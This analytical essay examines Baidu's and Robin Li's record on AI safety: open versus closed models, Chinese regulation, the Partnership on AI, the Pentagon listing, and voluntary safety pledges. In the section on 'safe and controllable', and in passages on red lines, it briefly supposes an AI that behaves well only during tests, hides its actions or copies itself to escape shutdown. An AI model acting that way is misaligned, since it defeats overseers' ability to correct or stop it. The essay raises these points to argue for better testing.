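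Li has sometimes been too quick to declare a problem solved. At the Harvard conference he said that false answers from chatbots had been "pretty much" solved, and that users of the best models could basically trust what they read. More than a year later, ERNIE 5.0 still missed about a quarter of the questions in SimpleQA, a hard test of factual knowledge.

In these remarks, Li doesn't discuss loss of control, the possibility that people could no longer correct or stop a capable AI system. Campbell gave him a chance to raise it by asking whether America was being reckless in dropping its safeguards. Li supported guardrails in general but spent most of his answer on the harm that early regulation could do to innovation. He also recalled the American calls in 2023 for a six-month pause, without discussing whether they were justified. Reports of his talks in Paris, at Harvard and in Shenzhen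 don't mention loss of control either. A few interviews are weak evidence of what he privately believes. Still, he runs a company whose agents complete a million tasks a week, and in public he argues for faster AI development on the assumption that AI will do what people want.

### Ng, Zhang and Wang Haifeng

In 2015, while he was Baidu's chief scientist, Andrew Ng said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He thought killer robots might come one day, but that nobody could do useful work on preventing them because nobody knew how to build them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Companies were spending billions to bring about human-level AI,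 while nobody was spending anything to overcrowd Mars, so Russell's comparison fits the facts better, and the case for it has grown stronger since.

Ng opposed the six-month pause in 2023, and in 2024 he campaigned against SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties on the developers of the largest models. He argued that governments should regulate applications and leave the underlying technology alone. He compared the technology to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and which its manufacturer can't make safe for every use. This is a good argument about most harms, but it works less well for a model that can give instructions for making a weapon or breaking into a computer network, because the danger exists before anyone builds a product that the rules would cover.

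Zhang Yaqin, Baidu's president until 2019, has by contrast warned of extreme risks from AI. In May 2023, by then at Tsinghua University, he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In March 2024 he joined Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing in signing a list of red lines, under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own or deceive its makers. He also co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. The paper, published in *Science*, called for much more safety research and for governments able to enforce standards.

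Ng has said that he struggles to see how AI could cause extinction, and the 2023 statement gives no mechanism. The red lines are more specific, but the one on deception is hard to test because a model that would deceive its makers might also behave well during the test. That seems more a reason to develop better tests, which the Science paper recommends, than to do without the red lines. Zhang said these things after he left Baidu, so we can't infer from them what he thought when he helped Li run the company.

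Wang Haifeng is the most hopeful of the three about AGI. In August 2023 he told a Baidu developers' conference that large language models had brought the dawn of AGI. He named four basic abilities (understanding, generating, reasoning and remembering) and said that the stronger a system is in them, the closer it comes to AGI. This measure can show progress but not how much is left, because it doesn't specify how strong the abilities must be. Wang's optimism contrasts with Li's later doubt that AGI exists, although the two could still agree on every product Baidu should build. Wang focuses on what the models can do and says little about what might go wrong.

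### From closed models to open weights

Li defended closed models in an internal speech on 11 April 2024, which Liu Jia (2024) reports in *Open-Source AI Models Are Relatively Insignificant, Baidu's Li Says*. Li argued that the best models in both China and the United States were closed, and that closed models responded faster and cost less to run. He also argued that openness didn't bring AI models the benefits it brings ordinary software, because a programmer can read Linux's code and repair it, but nobody can read a model's parameters and see why they have the values they do. Meta, he said, published its Llama models and still developed them alone.

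Li pressed hardest the argument that closed models earn money, which pays for computing power and talent. "Being closed source allows us to make money," he said, as quoted by TechNode (2024). He also explained why Baidu hadn't opened ERNIE Bot's model at its launch in 2023. According to *Robin Li does not open-source Wenxin Yiyan*, a forum post that repeats a Chinese news report, people inside the company had discussed the question intensely. Li's side won because the market was sure to have open models anyway, and one more from Baidu would make little difference.

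That July, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, he called open models a 智商税 (*zhishang shui*), usually translated as "IQ tax", which means money that people lose because they don't know any better. At the same conference, TMTPost reported, Fu Sheng, who heads the software company Cheetah Mobile, said the real "stupid tax" was paying for a closed model. Fu conceded that closed models might be slightly better, given how much money and labour went into them. In April, Zhou Hongyi of the security firm 360 had called the claim that open models are inferior "nonsense", according to Caixin's *China Debates Pros and Cons of Open-Source AI Models* (2024).

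Li's cost argument deserves more attention than the insults. An open model is free to download, but the user has to pay for processors to run it, and these cost the same whether busy or idle. Suppose a company keeps its processors busy 10 percent of the time, while a cloud service that pools many customers keeps the same processors busy 60 percent of the time. The company pays six times as much for each answer. The cloud service's saving is real, but it comes from sharing processors, which any cloud service can also do with an open model. Several competing services can offer the same open model, which pushes the price down further.

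Li was still arguing against open models in September 2024. Wallstreetcn's *Baidu CEO Robin Li's internal speech on the three major cognitive biases* (2024) reports that he told staff open models had no advantage in efficiency or cost and that the gap between models would widen. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best at a much lower price. R1 made it hard to keep arguing that open models were weak and expensive, and Baidu soon added it to its own search engine.

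In February 2025 Baidu announced that it would make ERNIE 4.5 open source from 30 June, which Fortune (2025) called a major strategic shift. Robin Li told investors he had learned from DeepSeek that opening a company's best models can greatly speed up their adoption. He said ERNIE 4.5 would be Baidu's best model yet and that he wanted customers to be able to try it more easily (Li Dan, 2025, *Baidu Says to Open-Source Best Model Ernie 4.5*). He added that any model, open or closed, becomes valuable only when it solves real problems at scale. He had said almost the same in Shanghai in July 2024, before the change in strategy.

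Li also kept his doubts about what openness means. He told Campbell that open models are really open-weight, because outsiders don't get the training data and can't reproduce the work. He said opening a model attracts attention but isn't the key to creating value. He did give up the claim that customers should always choose a closed model. Baidu's sources of revenue may have made this easier. A company that earns most of its AI money by renting out processors loses little when it gives a model away, and it may gain customers who need somewhere to run it.

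Baidu's turn to open models was also partial. Macao News' *Baidu 'throws a Molotov' into the AI world* (2025) reported that the June release covered some of Baidu's models. The early ERNIE models of 2019 had been free to download for years, but ERNIE 3.5 and 4.0, which ran the chatbot in its first years, stayed closed, as did the original X1 reasoning model. ERNIE 5.0 and 5.1 also appear to have stayed closed, and Baidu offers them through its own products and cloud. When Baidu published weights again in November 2026, it released ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, which has about an eighth as many parameters as ERNIE 5.0. Li's lesson from DeepSeek was about opening the best model, but since ERNIE 4.5 Baidu has mostly opened smaller ones.

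Li's reported explanations for keeping ERNIE closed in 2024 concern revenue, cost and performance, and those for releasing it in 2025 concern adoption. Safety played no visible part in either position, though it would have been a respectable reason for both. Keeping the weights closed avoids two risks: a developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, and anyone with modest resources can train away a model's refusals. Releasing them lets outside researchers examine the model for faults.

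## What have Li and Baidu promised on safety, and how do they deal with regulators?

In May 2018, almost five years before Baidu launched its chatbot, Li set out four principles of AI ethics. The company repeated them in its 2020 and 2022 environmental, social and governance reports. The highest principle is that AI should be "safe and controllable". MarTech Series' *Baidu's 2022 ESG Report Highlights "Safe and Controllable" as Highest Principle* lists the other three: AI should promote more equal access to technology and abilities, it should help people learn and grow instead of surpassing and replacing them, and its ultimate ideal is to bring humankind more freedom and possibilities.

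Taken literally, the principle that AI should not surpass people would forbid AGI. Baidu would also have broken it in 2015, when its speech recogniser made fewer mistakes than human transcribers. Li presumably meant it as a statement of purpose. All four principles describe what AI is for, and none names anything that Baidu will not build or sell.

EOS, which speaks to companies on behalf of institutional shareholders, began asking Baidu in 2019 to publish rules for its use of AI. According to EOS's *Baidu* (2025), the company answered a letter in 2020 with details of how it blocked harmful content and reduced bias, but the two sides did not meet on the subject until 2024. SCMP's *Baidu names JD.com CEO as independent director and sets up ethics committee* reports that Baidu set up a technology ethics committee in October 2023. In August 2024 Baidu published its "AI Ethics Measures", which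 put the committee in charge of oversight and provide for staff training. EOS welcomed the measures and suggested that Baidu add "no-go" areas, meaning uses of AI too risky to accept. EOS does not report an answer.

### What "safe and controllable" means

The Chinese phrase is 安全可控 (*anquan kekong*). *Anquan* means both safety from accidents and security against attackers, so translators often write "safe/secure", as in DigiChina's *Translation* of government-backed AI principles from 2019. Officials used the phrase long before Li applied it to AI. China's 2015 National Security Law calls for core information technology to be secure and controllable, largely out of concern about depending on foreign suppliers. In June 2019 a government expert committee made the phrase one of eight principles for responsible AI, as the Chinese text shows.

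The meaning of "controllable" for engineers is clearest in a draft pledge by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a Chinese industry body in which Baidu is one of 29 vice-chairs. In New America's *Translation* of the draft, a controllable system is, among other things, one that a person can take over. For example, a safety driver in a self-driving car can grab the wheel if the car does something strange.

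The draft *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, from China's industry ministry (MIIT), would require companies that build AI to set up ethics committees or hire outside ones. According to the English translation's summary, reviewers must confirm that a technology neither endangers lives nor undermines the social order led by the Communist Party. A chatbot could therefore fail a review for criticising the Party, even if no AI safety researcher would consider it dangerous. The government issued a final trial version of the measures in April 2026.

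Keeping control of advanced AI is harder than giving a person a way to take over. The safety driver can help because the car doesn't hide what it is doing or resist when someone turns the wheel. A more capable system might do both, for instance by behaving well during tests or by copying itself to another server before anyone shuts it down. Having an off switch doesn't show that a system won't do these things. Developers would need to test whether the model deceives them and whether it behaves differently when it seems to be unobserved.

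Chinese officials can use the phrase without addressing loss of control. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI, describes an essay in which the head of a security-linked research centre called for "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI but did not explicitly discuss that problem. But it also reports that in January 2025 a national standards committee had drafted plans for standards on loss of control. So the subject is open to discussion in China, and Baidu could say more about it than it does in its highest principle.

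### Joining and leaving the Partnership on AI

In October 2018, five months after Li announced his principles, Baidu became the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI, a US-led group in which companies and non-profits work on the ethics of AI. Zhang Yaqin, then Baidu's president, said that safety, fairness and transparency should not be an afterthought. Baidu staff were to join the group's working parties, one of which dealt with AI in safety-critical settings. Baidu had also published a safety report on self-driving cars that July.

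Baidu had left the Partnership on AI by 18 June 2020, as Knight reported in *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties*. It reportedly cited the membership fee and its recent financial difficulties. Baidu also said that it shared the group's vision and was discussing renewing its membership, according to IndiaAI, an Indian government site.

Money can't have been much of the reason Baidu left the Partnership on AI. *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI*, an article from Andrew Ng's teaching company DeepLearning.AI, repeats Wired's estimate that membership cost companies a few hundred thousand dollars, and compares that with Baidu's 2019 revenue of $15.4 billion. Even a fee of $500,000 would have been about 0.003 percent of that revenue. Baidu did have financial troubles, including its first quarterly loss since going public, in 2019. Companies in that position do cancel small subscriptions,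 but one that valued its membership would have kept it. The experts the article cites thought worsening relations between the United States and China had more to do with it, which is plausible but still a guess about motive. Zhang, who had spoken for Baidu when it joined, had also retired the previous October.

EOS claims in its case study that Baidu reaffirmed its active participation in the Partnership in 2020. The case study does not mention that Baidu left the Partnership that year.

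### Li and the Chinese state

Li has had a more direct way to influence policy than most chief executives. He was a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a body of prominent people that advises the government and meets each March. Its members cannot pass laws, but they can present proposals to officials and the press.

At the annual session in March 2019, Li asked for government-led research into AI ethics. China Daily (2019) quotes his argument that people will benefit more from AI only if the country has sound ethical norms and manages the new relationship between humans and machines. He worried specifically that companies might misuse or leak personal data. Technology Times (2019) adds that he wanted leading companies to take more responsibility for putting ethical principles into practice, and wanted more exchanges with other countries to reach a consensus.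 About fifteen months later, Baidu gave up its seat in the main international forum for such exchanges.

The rules that mattered most to Baidu came in 2023. Baidu launched ERNIE Bot in March, and in April the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI. On 26 June, while companies were waiting for the final version, Li told a conference in Qufu that legal frameworks and ethical standards were vital to healthy AI development and that developers should put risk prevention first, according to China Daily (2023). He also asked for mechanisms that allow experiments and later correction. China Daily also quoted him calling for a strategy that "coordinates technology advancement and safety controls".

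That wording closely follows an official slogan about coordinating development and security, so it is weak evidence of personal conviction. In practice, it asked for room to make mistakes, which fits what Li told Time two years later about the harm that early regulation could do.

The final rules took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services for the public in China, but not to research inside a company. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the regulator. Providers are also responsible for keeping out content that threatens state power or national unity. Baidu opened ERNIE Bot to everyone on 31 August, after the authorities had cleared it along with several competitors. For the previous five months, ordinary people had needed an invitation.

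Chinese regulators could therefore keep a Baidu chatbot from the public until they were satisfied with it, a power American regulators did not have over OpenAI at the time. This was a much stronger constraint than anything in Li's four principles, but it applied mainly to what the chatbot said, so an approved model could still be able to help someone break into a computer network.

On 24 August, a week before the public opening, Baidu published a white paper on security for large models. It covers the threats that companies face when they use such models, and the products Baidu offers to counter those threats. In a notice at the front, Baidu states that nothing in the paper is a guarantee to buyers of those products.

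### The Pentagon's list

On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Baidu, Alibaba, the car maker BYD and others to its list of companies that it believes aid the Chinese military. Deputy Defense Secretary Stephen Feinberg had told Congress in a letter dated 7 October 2025 that the three companies belonged on the list, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Cited Alibaba on China Military Aid in Oct. 7 Memo* (2025). In February 2026 the Pentagon posted a version that included Baidu, then took it down within minutes. The White House had objected for a reason unrelated to Baidu, which was that this version dropped two Chinese makers of memory chips, according to O'Keeffe's *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, three of China's biggest companies* (2026).

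Baidu rejects the US accusation that it supports China's military. Arise News' *US Flags Alibaba, Baidu, BYD Among Firms Allegedly Supporting China's Military* mentions strong denials from the companies. WireByte, a minor news site, reports that Baidu and Alibaba said they were not military companies and would look for ways to get off the list.

The immediate effect on Baidu is small. The Pentagon is barred from signing contracts with companies on its list from the end of June 2026, and limits on buying their products through third parties follow in June 2027, according to investingLive (2026). Baidu's American shares had fallen about 2 percent by that afternoon. The later rule could hurt more, since American defence suppliers may drop Baidu to protect their own contracts. A listing also sometimes comes before harsher trade restrictions.

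The listing is weak evidence that Baidu does military work. The Pentagon gave the general reason that the companies provide commercial services or make or export goods. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" requires private companies to work with the armed forces, and O'Keeffe points out that the Pentagon could in theory use this policy to justify listing almost any Chinese company with an American presence.

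Neither Li's four principles nor the pledge that Baidu signed in 2024 mentions weapons or military customers. A published rule against military work would have clearly fit the "no-go" areas that EOS suggested, and Baidu could have shown it to the Pentagon. However, a Chinese company may not be free to make that promise.

### The six commitments of December 2024

Baidu's most detailed safety promises are in the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). Baidu was one of the first 17 signatories, along with Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek and Zhipu. The pledge is voluntary but has some official weight, because the alliance works closely with CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry.

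Under the first commitment, Baidu must name a leader responsible for AI safety, set up a team to assess risks and define "realistic" risk baselines. It must also take appropriate precautions when it releases a model openly. This requirement became relevant six months later, when Baidu released the weights of ERNIE 4.5.

The second commitment requires specialists to red-team a model, which means deliberately trying to make it fail or do harm, before Baidu releases or updates it. For large models, the priorities are general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, health care, finance and law, where an unreliable model would hurt ordinary customers. These priorities do not include biological weapons or hacking.

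The third and fourth commitments are mostly good practice in information security. Baidu must watch for poisoned training data (examples that an attacker plants to corrupt a model), encrypt the data it handles when running its services, and stop models from leaking what users upload. It must also regularly attack its own infrastructure to find weaknesses, and have a plan that assigns responsibility if something goes wrong.

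The fifth asks for openness about what a model can do, where it falls short and how Baidu governs its safety. Baidu has partly addressed the first two points. The technical report for ERNIE 5.0 includes tests on which the model came last. But an outsider can't learn from a competition mathematics score whether the model would help with a cyberattack.

In the sixth commitment, Baidu promises to advance safety research and share the results. This is the only commitment that comes close to addressing loss of control, since signatories agree to assess "uncontrollable elements" in new applications such as AI agents and robots. Baidu has more reason than most signatories to do this research because it now uses tens of thousands of agents internally and runs a fleet of driverless taxis.

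### How the pledge differs from the Seoul commitments

Seven months earlier, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, compares the two pledges in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025). He finds some of the wording identical and thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. Both sets of signatories promise red-teaming, transparency and a safety organisation. The Chinese pledge is more thorough about data and infrastructure, and it has a line on open models.

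The Chinese promise sets no point at which a company must stop. A Seoul signatory must define in advance which risks would be intolerable, publish how it will measure them and, in the extreme case, "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", as MLex (2025) quotes the text. Suppose tests show that a new model gives an amateur real help in making a pathogen, and no safeguard reliably prevents it. The Seoul promise would require the company to hold the model back. Under the Chinese promise, the company could release it as long as it had run tests, had a process for handling risks and told the public about the model's limitations. The "risk baselines" in the first Chinese commitment might work as thresholds, but each company sets its own, and the text includes no consequence for crossing them.

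Baidu did not sign the Seoul commitments in May 2024, when Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory. It was still absent from the British government's list on 7 February 2025, when an update added MiniMax and 01.AI. Singer writes that the organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit, and he does not think that those that stayed away necessarily lacked interest. He suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive at a time when the Chinese government wanted to show that it was embracing AI. Three smaller Chinese companies did sign, so this would explain the text of the Chinese pledge better than Baidu's absence from Seoul.

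Baidu's signature on the Seoul commitments might not have changed much, though specific promises at least make it possible to catch a company breaking them. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a 2025 commentary, calls compliance patchy worldwide and finds that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments.

### The 2025 framework and the evidence of practice

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT and its partners presented a revised pledge under the name of CnAISDA, a network of Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks that describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) keeps the first five commitments almost word for word. The sixth now includes assessing how people might abuse AI in frontier fields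 and preventing abuse in high-risk situations. A new seventh commitment covers international cooperation, including sharing experience in identifying and controlling risks.

The addition on misuse is an improvement, although the text doesn't define the frontier fields. CAICT's head was more specific at the same event, where he warned about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that the revision removed the references to agents and robots. The revision also removed the promise to assess "uncontrollable elements". These cuts make the new version weaker on AI that people can't control, just as agents were about to become Baidu's main product.

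Sources disagree on whether companies had to sign again. AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek and other important companies were conspicuously absent from this second round. Critics of the article replied that the new text was a plan for future work that nobody had yet been asked to sign, and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they were carrying out the first pledge. Concordia's account fits the critics' version better, because it describes five new companies joining the original 17, which include Baidu. The framework as CAICT published it lists no company signatories, so Baidu's signature on the 2024 text does not show that it accepted the 2025 changes.

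CAICT followed up by asking the signatories to report on their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025, and it pointed them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's risk frameworks as examples. This led to a website with short summaries of 43 common practices, which Concordia found too generic to reveal much about what any one company does. The summaries show that Chinese companies red-team their models, but not who tested ERNIE, for which dangers, or whether a bad result ever delayed a release.

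Baidu's ethics committee, its 2024 measures and its signature are therefore the main evidence that it takes the pledge seriously. They are evidence of organisation, but a customer or regulator could not use them to judge how dangerous a particular model is. CAICT itself wrote in a January 2026 report that defences for AI were still at an exploratory stage and that testing had become harder.

In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia published a more specific framework, with red lines and early warning signs for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception of developers, self-replication and AI research that escapes human control. They then tested 18 large models against it. Baidu could tell the public its own limits without adopting a foreign standard.
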